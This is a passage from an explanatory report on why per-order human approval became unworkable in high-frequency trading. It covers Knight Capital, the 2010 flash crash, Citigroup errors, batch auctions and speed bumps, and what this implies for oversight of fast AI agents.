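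Even a reviewer who noticed nothing would have limited the damage by being slow. At three seconds per order, one person could have approved 900 orders in 45 minutes. At the average loss of about $115 per trade, 900 trades would have cost roughly $100,000. But the router handled about 1 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares, and a single reviewer would also have brought that business to a halt. Keeping up with the 4 million trades would have taken about 4,400 reviewers. Each would have seen only a tiny part of the orders and might well have missed the repetition.

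Human approval would have been far more useful a few days earlier, during the installation. The SEC concluded that a second check could have revealed the missed server and prevented the event.

A simple automated check would also have worked. Trades that Knight could not match to a customer's order went into an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. The firm ended up with $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, which built up at an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatically enforced limit would have stopped the router in about a second. Instead, Knight relied on people to watch a screen that did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

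Knight paid $12 million in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the market access rule. The SEC blamed poor reviews of the firm's controls and did not suggest that Knight had left out checks to save time.

### The sale that sped up as others traded

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 began when a mutual fund manager deliberately set an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The official account is a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of the report's summary.

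The algorithm was set to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts it sold and soon began reselling them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Every 1,000 contracts they traded among themselves raised the algorithm's sales target by 90, although no new long-term buyer had appeared.

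The E-Mini index future fell more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied, and CME Group reports that the E-Mini rose from about 1,056 to 1,097 in the next three minutes.

The fund was not competing on speed, so a person could have approved its orders. A trader releasing the contracts in blocks of 500 would have had to make one decision every eight seconds to finish the sale in the same 20 minutes, and would have seen the price falling. In an earlier sale of at least this size, the same fund entered some orders by hand and took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This suggests that human approval might have helped, but the earlier sale also used algorithms that took account of price and time. A price limit in the 2010 algorithm might have helped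 as much as human approval.

It is also unclear how much of the crash the sale explains. By 2:45, investors other than the fast traders and middlemen had sold about 30,000 more contracts than they had bought. The algorithm had sold 35,000 by then, enough to account for the whole gap. But it sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes, while prices were rising fast. A large sale was evidently not enough to push the price down when there were willing buyers.

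In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit". Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official explanation did not convince everyone in the industry. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, with manipulating the E-Mini through large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year, but how much his orders contributed to the crash remains disputed. Requiring him to approve each order would not have prevented the manipulation, because he placed the orders on purpose.

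*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), is the most detailed study of the fast traders' part and uses records that identified the account behind each trade. In a 2014 revision, they conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. These firms often take the last few contracts available at a price just before it moves, which leaves slower traders to deal at the next price. On a calm day this only speeds up small price changes, but when many people are selling, it speeds up the fall.

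The analysis by Kirilenko and colleagues is not an independent check on the official report, because the report drew on an early version of it. They also could not measure how much this behaviour costs ordinary market makers, since the CFTC had closed academic access to the data. Their evidence on who traded is still strong, and it suggests that a reviewer at a high-frequency firm would have had little reason to object, because buying the last 100 contracts at a price is an ordinary order.

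### When the decision went back to people

People did get to decide in the second half of the crash, when the prices of individual shares fell. Many market makers' systems paused automatically so that traders and risk managers could judge whether to continue. They had to consider whether the prices were real, whether exchanges would later cancel the trades, and whether there had been a disaster they had not yet heard about.

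Many trading firms decided to quote worse prices or to stop trading. Some traded by hand, but trading volume had risen almost tenfold and they could follow only some of their usual shares. Each decision was reasonable for the firm that made it, but when so many firms withdrew at once, some shares had almost no genuine offers left.

Orders to trade at any price then reached "stub quotes", which market makers post at absurd prices only to meet a duty to quote. Some shares traded at one cent and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made within 20 minutes at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier levels. Buyers and sellers returned once staff had checked their data and systems, so human review helped to end this part of the crash, although the wait for that review had helped to cause it.

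### Smaller runaway programs

Knight's failure was unusual mainly in its size. The Chicago Fed found that two of four brokers whose clients had direct access, two-thirds of the trading firms it interviewed, and every exchange had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm. One trading firm had two, and a mistake in fixing the first caused the second.

In 2009 an exchange stopped acknowledging orders for almost two minutes, and one client's program sent it 999,000 orders in that time. That is more than 8,000 a second, so approving them as they arrived, at three seconds each, would have taken about 25,000 people. Clark and Ranjan report that exchange staff noticed the orders, called the firm and deleted them at its request. A single person approving orders would probably have stopped after a few went unacknowledged and telephoned the exchange. The exchange now forces a similar pause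 by refusing new messages from a firm until it has acknowledged the old ones.

In other cases, people were part of the cause. One firm forgot to reset a message counter by hand at the end of the day. The next day, its system lost track of some of its trades and bought and sold 30 million shares, which lost the firm $500,000. In October 2008, shortly before the market closed, another firm switched off its risk system as a test, at the request of a company that was about to buy it. The risk system had been blocking a fault nobody knew about. Within 40 seconds, the trading system had bought $17 million to $18 million of securities, and the firm could not meet the margin payments.

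### A person who clicked OK

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's futures trade. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order was for $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

The trader did check the order, but looked at only one field. A price feed had failed and the system had used a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

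According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a box then appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override all the warnings that could be overridden, and chose to override. A second box showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Automated limits then did most of the work:

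| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by limits that the trader could not override | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automated controls after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

By the time the trader cancelled the basket, 14 minutes after placing it, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by about 4 per cent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. Citigroup would have sold far more if the selling algorithm had not spread the orders over the day. An algorithm built for speed would have given the trader much less time to find the mistake.

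Citigroup's New York desk had limited the value of a whole basket since 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The London desk had no such limit, though one at that level would have stopped every order. Another control suspended trading in a share when its price moved beyond a set threshold. Staff had raised that threshold from 5 to 15 per cent at the start of the pandemic and never reviewed the change.

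This counts against human approval, but only the kind in which traders approve their own orders. The trader saw the number they expected to see. A colleague without that expectation might have questioned the $196 billion figure. Other people at Citigroup were monitoring the orders, but only after they had gone out. The team on duty received 284 alerts about large orders and did not act on them, and meanwhile called other desks to ask why the market was falling. A second team's system filtered out most of the alerts. It sent an e-mail 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

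Warnings had also become routine. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, describes an incident on the same desk in November 2020. A trader closed a price-limit warning that turned out to matter, and explained that such warnings appeared often. Internal reviews that year found that managers did not monitor how traders used their power to override.

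In 2018, Citigroup staff got around an automated check on order size. A client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares between accounts, which required a purchase and a matching sale. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part with no price limit. That order pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

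### What people and programs each catch

A person can notice that an order makes no sense even if nobody has written a rule against it. Citigroup's basket was the kind of clerical error that brokers' staff used to look for, and a colleague might have questioned the mutual fund's choice of an algorithm that ignored the price.

Knight's trades and the 999,000 orders were alarming only in total, and automatic limits on positions and message rates are designed to catch such totals. But these programs catch only what they have been programmed to detect. Staff at one exchange told Clark and Ranjan that they could not easily detect an algorithm that built up a position slowly, without moving the price much. A person who looked at the trading firm's positions at the end of the day might do better.

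Automated checks can also fail without anyone noticing. In early 2021, Citigroup switched off a check in its order router that it considered redundant because another system already ran it. A software bug also disabled the router's test for duplicate orders. That May, the router sent more than a million orders for a single share, at about 600 a second. The staff who monitored the algorithm received no warning, because the warnings came from the disabled test.

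### Pauses and kill switches

A pause or a kill switch gives people a decision after the orders have started. A kill switch stops a firm's trading and cancels its waiting orders, and some also work automatically when the firm reaches a limit. The cases differ widely in how long it took to stop the orders:

| Case | Who or what intervened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| E-Mini, 2010 | The exchange's automatic pause | 13 minutes after the large sale began |
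| 999,000 orders, 2009 | Exchange staff, by telephone | Orders arrived for almost 2 minutes |
| Knight, 2012 | Knight's staff | 45 minutes |
| Citigroup, 2021 | Citigroup's technical staff | 18 minutes after the exchange noticed |
| Citigroup, 2022 | The trader | 14 minutes |

In the 2021 case, Citigroup's technical staff asked the trading desk for approval before they cancelled the parent order. The router was sending 600 orders a second, and it sent about 650,000 of its million orders in the 18 minutes after the exchange noticed the problem. The Prudential Regulation Authority does not say how much of that time was spent getting approval, but a firm that requires permission to stop a program should expect it to keep sending orders while staff wait.

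The five-second pause in the E-Mini was too short for much human thought. It mainly gave new buy orders time to arrive, and Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more pauses of this kind. After the crash, US exchanges began pausing trading in any large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, which gives a trader enough time to read the news and check a position.

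When the Chicago Fed carried out its interviews, most of the brokers already had a kill switch, and one could also cut the power to its clients' servers. Three of the five exchanges offered some version of a kill switch. One broker told Clark and Ranjan that one of the largest US share exchanges accepted kill-switch requests only by telephone or fax.

Stopping everything is risky, because a firm may have bought shares in one market and not yet sold the matching futures in another. Some market makers therefore choose to leave their quotes in the order book even when they lose their connection to the exchange. A person has to weigh that risk against the damage a faulty program may be doing, often before anyone knows what is wrong. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and its loss grew by an average of about $10 million for each minute its staff spent looking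 for the cause.

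## Could slower markets bring people back into each decision?

A pause gives people time to decide after trading has gone wrong. Some economists and exchanges want to slow trading all day instead, either by collecting orders for a short interval and trading them together or by delaying orders on their way to the matching engine. Their aim is to make a lead of a few microseconds worthless, but a long enough delay could also bring back human approval. A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button and at least three seconds to glance at an order.

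### One price every tenth of a second

In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a fixed interval, such as 100 milliseconds, and keeps them secret until the interval ends. It then finds the price at which the most shares can trade, and everyone who trades gets that price.

Suppose buyers want 300 shares at up to $10.03, 200 at up to $10.02 and 400 at up to $10.00. Sellers offer 200 shares at $9.99 or more, 200 at $10.01 or more and 400 at $10.02 or more.

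| Price | Shares buyers would take | Shares sellers would supply | Shares that could trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.03 | 300 | 800 | 300 |
| $10.02 | 500 | 800 | 500 |
| $10.01 | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| $10.00 | 900 | 200 | 200 |
| $9.99 | 900 | 200 | 200 |

The exchange sets the price at $10.02, and 500 shares trade. Sellers who asked for less sell all 400 of their shares, which leaves 100 for those who asked for exactly $10.02. If two firms each offered 200 shares at that price, each sells 50, even if one order arrived 40 milliseconds before the other. The exchange then publishes the result, and unfilled orders go into the next auction.

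A small lead matters only for news that arrives just before an auction. Suppose one firm needs 500 microseconds to react and its rival needs 499. If news arrives 600 microseconds before the auction, both can use it, and if it arrives 400 microseconds before, neither can. The faster firm gains only when the news falls within the one microsecond between their limits. Budish and colleagues express this as a fraction:

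share of news for which the lead matters = lead ÷ interval = 1 ÷ 100,000

In London, an average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day. At that rate, a one-microsecond lead would matter about once every 186 trading days.

Fast firms that have the same news also have to outbid each other. In the earlier example of sniping, the first order to arrive bought a share worth $10.03 for $10.005. In an auction, a sniper who bids $10.01 loses to one who bids $10.02, and competition pushes the price towards $10.03. The market maker then loses almost nothing. (If only one firm has the news in time, it still gets the bargain.)

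An auction every 100 milliseconds would mean 234,000 auctions a day for each US stock. Budish and colleagues chose very short intervals because they wanted to change the market as little as possible. They feared that some older proposals, which had only three auctions a day, would have unintended effects, for example on derivatives markets.

Batching also delays prices, because no trade can reveal a new price between auctions. Aldridge argues that the total cost is U-shaped, because long intervals leave prices out of date and very short ones still allow some sniping. In her simulation, traders as a group did 52 per cent better on a continuous exchange than in batch auctions, partly because even the most urgent traders had to wait half an interval on average. That is a serious objection to auctions every few minutes, but with a 100-millisecond interval the average wait is 50 milliseconds,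 which hardly matters to anyone who isn't competing on speed.

### A coil of fibre 38 miles long

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange deliberately adds to some or all orders. The best-known one belongs to IEX, which has run a US stock exchange since 2016. Judge Rosenbaum (2026) explains in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* that every incoming order, including a market maker's, travels through a 38-mile coil of fibre, which adds 350 microseconds.

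The coil delays a market maker's cancellation as much as a sniper's order, so IEX relies on its own software to protect market makers. The software receives prices from other exchanges without the delay. When those prices suggest that a quote is about to become stale, the software changes or cancels it. News takes between 185 and 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, so IEX can often act before the sniper's order leaves the coil.

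At first IEX used this method only for orders it did not display publicly. The SEC approved it for displayed orders in 2020, and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged the decision in court and lost. IEX had shown that 24 per cent of its trading took place in the 0.007 per cent of the day (less than two seconds) when its software expected a price change. Trading in those moments ran at more than 3,000 times its average rate. This pattern is strong evidence that firms were sniping on IEX, though it doesn't show how much investors save when IEX stops the sniping.

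In September 2025 the SEC also approved the design for options. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price, so its value changes with the share's price. US exchanges list about 11,000 shares and similar securities but about 1.5 million options, and a market maker may have to change thousands of quotes when one share's price moves. One market maker told the SEC it spent at least $10 million a year to reduce its losses to snipers, and another said the cost of the race had driven it out of the business.

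Citadel Securities, which handles about 30 per cent of US options trading, went to court again, objecting that IEX withdraws a market maker's quote when the price is moving against that firm but leaves it in place when the price is moving in the firm's favour. Traders could not avoid such quotes, because other exchanges must send certain orders to whichever exchange shows the best price. Three competing options exchanges supported Citadel.

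The court rejected the challenge in May 2026. Rosenbaum answered that an order has not matched with anything while it is still in the coil, so the market maker isn't backing out of a trade. She also accepted the SEC's view that protected market makers would quote better prices to everyone else. But the court asked only whether the SEC had acted reasonably and had enough evidence. Much of that evidence came from market makers who stood to benefit, and nobody could yet measure the effect because the exchange had not opened.

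IEX's options exchange opened on 2 October 2026. According to OCC (2026), the clearing house for US options, IEX handled just over 4 per cent of US stock trading in the third quarter of 2026, or about 8.5 per cent of trading on exchanges. An exchange with a speed bump can therefore attract business, but after ten years most trading still takes place elsewhere.

### Delays for some orders, and delays by lottery

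An exchange can also protect market makers without price-prediction software by delaying orders that would trade immediately, but not cancellations. With a one-millisecond delay, a market maker can cancel an outdated quote before a sniper who is less than one millisecond faster can trade against it. Eurex began delaying such orders by one millisecond in some share options in 2019. In Canada, TSX Alpha had introduced a random delay of one to three milliseconds in 2015, exempting orders that only added new quotes and were large enough.

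US regulators have been less willing to allow delays that apply only to some orders. In 2020 the SEC rejected Cboe's plan for a four-millisecond delay on its EDGA exchange that would apply only to orders that take a waiting offer, saying Cboe had not shown that the rule would treat traders fairly. The Chicago Stock Exchange withdrew a similar plan for a 350-microsecond delay in 2018. NYSE American introduced a delay on all orders, modeled on IEX's, in 2017 and dropped it two years later.

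The SEC had reason to be cautious, because a market maker can use such a delay against ordinary investors as well as snipers. Suppose a pension fund buys the same share on three exchanges at once, and one of them has a four-millisecond delay. The market maker there sees the fund's trades on the other two within a fraction of a millisecond and cancels its offer before the fund's delayed order arrives. The fund's broker can avoid this by sending that order four milliseconds early if the delay is fixed, but can't time it exactly if the delay is random.

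Currency platforms have used random delays mainly to reduce the value of a lead. ParFX, which a group of banks launched in 2013, held each order for between 20 and 80 milliseconds. If two orders arrive one microsecond apart and each gets its own random delay within that range of 60,000 microseconds, the earlier one stays ahead with a probability of about

½ + 1 ÷ 60,000 = 50.002 per cent

Even a lead of a full millisecond raises the probability to only 51.7 per cent. In the same year, EBS, a larger platform, began collecting orders for a few milliseconds and releasing them in random order.

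Random order delays remove most of the reason to buy a faster link, but they don't stop sniping. If four snipers and a market maker each draw a delay, the market maker still loses four times out of five. A firm could also send ten copies of an order to get ten chances at a short delay, unless the platform gives each firm only one draw.

### Taiwan gives up its auctions

Taiwan's stock exchange switched from batch auctions to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. It had held its batch auctions every five seconds since 2014 and was the only major market to use them all day, according to BloombergQuint's *Taiwan Rolls Out New Trading System at Precisely Wrong Time*. The exchange expected continuous trading to be more efficient and to give investors more information before they traded, Taipei Times (2020) reported on the day of the switch.

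Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared Taiwan's 100 largest companies with similar companies in South Korea. The pandemic was disrupting both markets, so their main comparison leaves out February, March and April 2020. They estimated these changes relative to Korea:

| Measure | Change after the switch |
|---|---|
| Market makers' losses to better-timed orders | +36.4% |
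| What market makers kept after those losses | −10.9% |
| Spread that investors actually paid | +5.1% |
| Gap between the best displayed prices | +13.3% |
| Shares on offer at the best prices | −3.4% (weak evidence) |

Budish and colleagues' theory predicts the first change, since market makers are easier to snipe when orders arrive one at a time. But market makers also accepted a smaller margin, perhaps because they could now sell unwanted shares without waiting for the next auction. In the most heavily traded companies, the losses to snipers outweighed this saving, and trading became more expensive. In the least traded of the 100, the two effects cancelled out.

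Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compares Taiwan with Hong Kong and reaches the opposite conclusion about cost. It reports narrower spreads, more trading and more stable prices after Taiwan switched to continuous trading. Citadel Securities has an obvious interest in continuous trading, but its choice of comparison market could also explain some of the difference between the findings. The later study that Aldridge cites found that trading became cheaper in the shares of small and medium-sized companies. This doesn't contradict Indriawan and colleagues, who looked only at large companies.

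Taiwan's results may not carry over to other countries. Sellers in Taiwan pay a tax of 30 basis points, or 15 for market makers, so a sniper who buys a share and resells it needs a much larger price move than in London to make a profit. Taiwan's auctions were also 50 times as long as the 100 milliseconds Budish and colleagues suggest. The evidence suggests that batching reduces sniping in large companies' shares, but it is less clear whether investors pay less overall.

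### Why exchanges keep selling speed

*A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) argues that exchanges have little reason to end the race. The same stock trades on many US exchanges and brokers can easily move between them, so competition has pushed trading fees close to zero. Budish's talk on this work, *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (2023), puts the average fee at $0.0001 per share for each side of a trade. At that rate, an exchange that matches a billion shares a day would earn about $50 million a year. US stock exchanges together earn more than $1 billion a year from co-location, fast data and other speed services.

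In the model, the first exchange to introduce batch auctions would win business because brokers would send orders to the cheaper market, but it would lose that advantage once rivals copied it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five exchanges each earn $200 million a year from selling speed. One switches to auctions and earns $500 million in the first year. Then the other four switch too, trading fees stay near zero and nobody can sell speed any more. Over three years, the first exchange earns about $500 million, when it would have earned $600 million if no exchange had switched. If every exchange expects its rivals to copy it, all of them may keep the old design.

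Another reason may be that exchanges charge by volume. Indriawan and colleagues found that trading volume rose after Taiwan's switch, probably because sniping itself produces trades. Investors are also unlikely to campaign for change, because sniping costs each of them only about half a basis point, while the few firms that win most races have a lot of money at stake.

Budish thinks a legal requirement would certainly bring in batch auctions and that a smaller push from regulators might be enough. Neither the United States nor the European Union has such a requirement in 2026. In 2021 the SEC allowed Cboe to hold batch auctions on one of its smaller exchanges, but Cboe planned to run them beside its continuous order book, as several European exchanges do. According to a 2019 review by the EU regulator ESMA, which Aldridge cites, 99.9 per cent of orders in Europe's auctions took their price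 from another market. Those auctions are therefore a poor test of what would happen if auctions replaced continuous trading.

### Too short for a person, long enough for a check

| Delay | Length | Compared with human reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| IEX's coil | 0.35 milliseconds | about 1/660 |
| Eurex's delay | 1 millisecond | about 1/230 |
| TSX Alpha's delay | 1 to 3 milliseconds | at most about 1/77 |
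| Cboe's rejected delay | 4 milliseconds | about 1/58 |
| ParFX's random delay | 20 to 80 milliseconds | at most about a third |
| Proposed batch auction | 100 milliseconds | less than half |
| Taiwan's former auction | 5 seconds | about 20 times |
| Pause in one US share | 5 minutes | about 1,300 times |
| US market-wide pause | 15 minutes | about 3,900 times |

The speed bumps and the proposed auction are too short for a person to press a button, let alone read an order. They could reduce what firms spend on the race, but a program would still have to decide on each order.

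Even Taiwan's five seconds between auctions would not have made a human reviewer competitive. The formula for a microsecond lead also works for a person's delay. If a reviewer needs three seconds and a program needs almost none, a market maker with a reviewer would miss 3 ÷ 5, or 60 per cent, of the news between auctions, giving the program an advantage.

Short auctions could do more to improve the automated checks that replaced people than to bring people back, because firms could run thorough checks and still compete. With auctions every 100 milliseconds, a 125-microsecond risk check would put a firm at a disadvantage for only about one piece of news in 800, instead of in nearly every close race.

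Trading halts are long enough for people to make decisions. US exchanges now pause trading in a share for five minutes if it cannot trade within a set price range for 15 seconds. They stop all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halt was triggered on four days in March 2020.

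During a trading halt, people decide whether their firm should keep trading and at roughly what prices. In five minutes, a person could review about 100 orders, as many as a busy program can send in a tenth of a second. When trading resumes, the programs again send orders without human approval.

Halts also create problems for investors who want to sell. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for the day after a 7 per cent fall. It was triggered twice in the first week, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and regulators suspended it. Many thought investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped. In August 2026, Taiwan shortened its cooling-off periods because investors complained that longer pauses had kept them from adjusting their portfolios during a sell-off, according to TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Stock Exchange Eases Trading Rules To Boost Liquidity*.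 Analysts warned that prices could swing more widely as a result.

### The price of a market slow enough for review

If a reviewer needs three seconds, auctions would have to be five minutes apart for that delay to matter for only 1 per cent of the news. A share whose price typically moves 1 per cent in a day would then move noticeably while investors waited:

| Time between auctions | Auctions per day | News that a three-second reviewer would miss | Typical price move during the average wait |
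|---|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | 234,000 | All of it | 0.15 basis points |
| 5 seconds | 4,680 | 60% | 1 basis point |
| 5 minutes | 78 | 1% | 8 basis points |
| 130 minutes | 3 | 0.04% | 41 basis points |

Such moves would even out for most investors, but the market maker would charge for the risk. If it bought shares in one auction, it could not sell them until the next, and over those five minutes the price would typically move about 11 basis points. If it charged investors only a tenth of that, trading would cost them about 1 basis point more, roughly twice what they might save if sniping ended. A fund that trades $1 billion would pay about $100,000 extra. This is a rough estimate, and the cost could be much higher in a crisis, when prices move faster.

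The reviewers' wages would matter less, at least for shares. A market maker with one offer to buy and one to sell in each of 11,000 securities would need about 220 reviewers, costing about $43,000 a day at $30 an hour. For 1.5 million options, it would need 30,000 reviewers, costing almost $6 million a day. It would probably stop quoting most options first.

*Equity exchanges prepare for 23/5 trading on Sunday* (Graham, 2026) reports that NYSE, Nasdaq, Cboe and two smaller US exchanges plan to start trading 23 hours a day, five days a week, on 6 December 2026. Reviewers would have to cover about three and a half times as many hours, many of them at night when few orders arrive.

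Longer intervals would make review practical, but firms could still leave it out, as currency dealers do when they let a computer decide during a last-look window of several seconds. A regulator would have to require a person's approval for each order. If the rule applied to every firm, rivals without reviewers could no longer offer better prices, and an interval of five or ten seconds might be enough. The regulator would also have to verify that a person had looked at each order. A keystroke wouldn't prove this, because a machine can type orders, as Peterffy's did.

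## What does this precedent show about AI agents that compete on speed?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal, with little or no human input at each one. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that is trained on text and can write code and operate other software. People use agents to trade shares, negotiate, buy things, defend computer networks and write software. An owner who insists on approving every action may lose to rivals whose agents act without waiting for a person, as a market maker would if a person reviewed each of its orders.

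### What writers on AI take from trading

The closest comparison is in *Virtual Agent Economies* by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025). They expect people to have personal AI assistants that bargain with one another over, say, the last room in a hotel. Each user would want an assistant that gets better deals than the rest, which could lead to ever faster bargaining that they call high-frequency negotiation. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people will often be unable to oversee them in real time, and guardrails have to be in place beforehand. They also suggest a separate currency for agents, which would make it harder for a crash among agents to spread to the ordinary economy.

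Their main example of such a crash is the flash crash of 2010, which they attribute to trading algorithms. That is a little too simple, because a person chose to start a large sale and high-frequency traders' algorithms then made the fall in prices worse.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that agents that act at superhuman speed and in large numbers are difficult to oversee. They add that even where oversight works, having to approve each step removes part of the benefit, because people use agents to avoid taking every step themselves.

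Budish and colleagues blamed the speed race on the rule that rewards the first message. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, apply the same reasoning to AI. Alignment usually means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. Inverso and colleagues argue that this may not be enough in a market that rewards speed, because racing can be rational there. They present no experiment, but the history of trading supports their argument, since the snipers' programs did exactly what their owners wanted and the race still happened.

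*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) is about a different race, between the companies that develop AI. It defines people as having control only if they can detect a serious problem and intervene in time to change the outcome. It cites trading halts, whose triggers exchanges set in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each AI company to publish how long a new system took to build and how long an independent team needed to check it. People could do this checking if the company waited for them, and Rosenbacke and colleagues call the failure to wait a choice. An AI company that skips the check is therefore more like a broker that drops its risk checks to keep its clients than like a sniper, who could not use a human reviewer.

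*From Firms to Computation* (2025) draws the more hopeful lesson that trading firms learned to supervise their algorithms on several timescales, from circuit breakers that act within milliseconds to daily risk reviews and quarterly policy changes. But Knight Capital's yearly review and signed certificate did not prevent its losses. The paper also says that firms with transparent oversight had fewer flash crashes, but it supports this by quoting a proposal for stricter regulation, not a comparison of firms.

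### The conditions that made approval unworkable

Approval of each order became unworkable in high-frequency trading because four conditions held at once:

- The first to act takes the prize.
- A single action is worth little.
- Actions are numerous and standard, each with the same few fields.
- A delay costs money at once.

Human review of each action is expensive when actions are low in value and high in volume, but it is impossible at any wage when agents compete on speed. In trading, though, orders had a standard form, so a program could take over part of the reviewer's job.

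Other uses of agents meet these conditions only in part:

| Use | Does the first to act win? | Is each action worth little? | Are actions numerous and standard? | Does a delay cost money at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trading for individual investors | Rarely | No | Standard, but usually few | Seldom much |
| Selling to buyers' agents | Often, in one simulation | No | Fairly | Yes, if a rival gets the sale |
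| Negotiation | Only against rival bidders | Offers yes, contracts no | Many offers, few contracts | Near a deadline |
| Cyber defence | Often | No | Numerous but varied | Yes, during an attack |
| Software work | No | Usually, with rare disasters | Numerous but varied | Yes, while the agent waits |

### How long an agent takes

Agents that run on language models are slow by an exchange's standards. *The World Won't Wait* (2026), which tests agents in games, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol takes about 19 seconds per response. A person can press a button in a quarter of a second, so even a human would beat this model to a stale quote, and a chip would beat both. A language model could still write the rules that a high-frequency firm's chips follow.

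*LOLPlay* (2026) measured another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, in the video game League of Legends. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) timed an agent that helps people bargain, and *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) timed a program that supervises other agents. For a share-trading design called TradingAgents, Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured more than four minutes per decision. A person's three-second glance would lengthen these times by very different proportions:

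| Agent | Time per response | Increase from a three-second glance |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising program, quick judgement only | 0.3 seconds | 1,000% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 7.5 seconds | 40% |
| Bargaining agent | 10.6 seconds | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 16.7 seconds | 18% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 19 seconds | 16% |
| Supervising program with full reasoning | 30 seconds | 10% |
| TradingAgents | over 4 minutes | about 1% |

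A person can review a simple share order in three seconds. A contract or a piece of code takes longer to read, and the reviewer may be away from the screen. But most of these agents are slow enough that a quick review would not leave their owners too far behind to compete.

Competition could change that. With its effort setting on low, GPT-6 Astra responded 43.9 times per episode instead of 27.1, which gave it more chances to react to the game. *System1-Arena* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers matched a model's size to the time available and got better results in a trading simulation and a fighting game.

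An agent saves this time by reasoning less or by using a smaller model, which can make its decisions worse. In *The World Won't Wait*, GPT-6.1-sol beat a faster model called Jev in five of six types of game when the game paused for each response. An owner under pressure may still prefer the faster agent, much as some trading firms ran fewer risk checks on the strategies that depended most on speed. Extra speed has not yet been enough to make agents good at such games, and no model in the test averaged more than 16.62 out of 100.

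### Agents that trade for individual investors

Robinhood, a US broker for individual investors, began offering trading agents to all its roughly 29 million customers in September 2026. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that a customer can tell the agent in plain English to buy 200 dollars of a share or to look for opportunities overnight. More than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents under an earlier version, and agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform.

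That is about 200 transactions per account. If each were an order that took three seconds to review, the average customer would spend ten minutes a day approving orders. Use probably varies widely between accounts, since The Information reported in July that customers were mostly experimenting with them and that some used them more for research than for trading.

Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* states that customers review each trade before the agent places it unless they turn approvals off. A customer buying $200 of a share doesn't need to beat a rival by microseconds, so most customers could keep approvals on and lose little. But a strategy that runs while the customer sleeps can't wait for approval.

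Slow agents can still crash a market if they all decide the same way. Wang and Saxena asked three language models what they would do with a shareholding in various situations, then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents followed the answers. After one fake headline, 400 agents crashed the price in every run, even though each agent made a decision only once every four minutes. Each agent sold all its shares in a single order.

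A simulated market crash was deeper when AI agents made decisions more often. The agents did not start the crash, and without them the price fell 9.2 per cent. With 400 agents that followed the answers of one model, DeepSeek, the price fell 17.3 per cent when they decided every four minutes and 35.9 per cent when they decided every minute.

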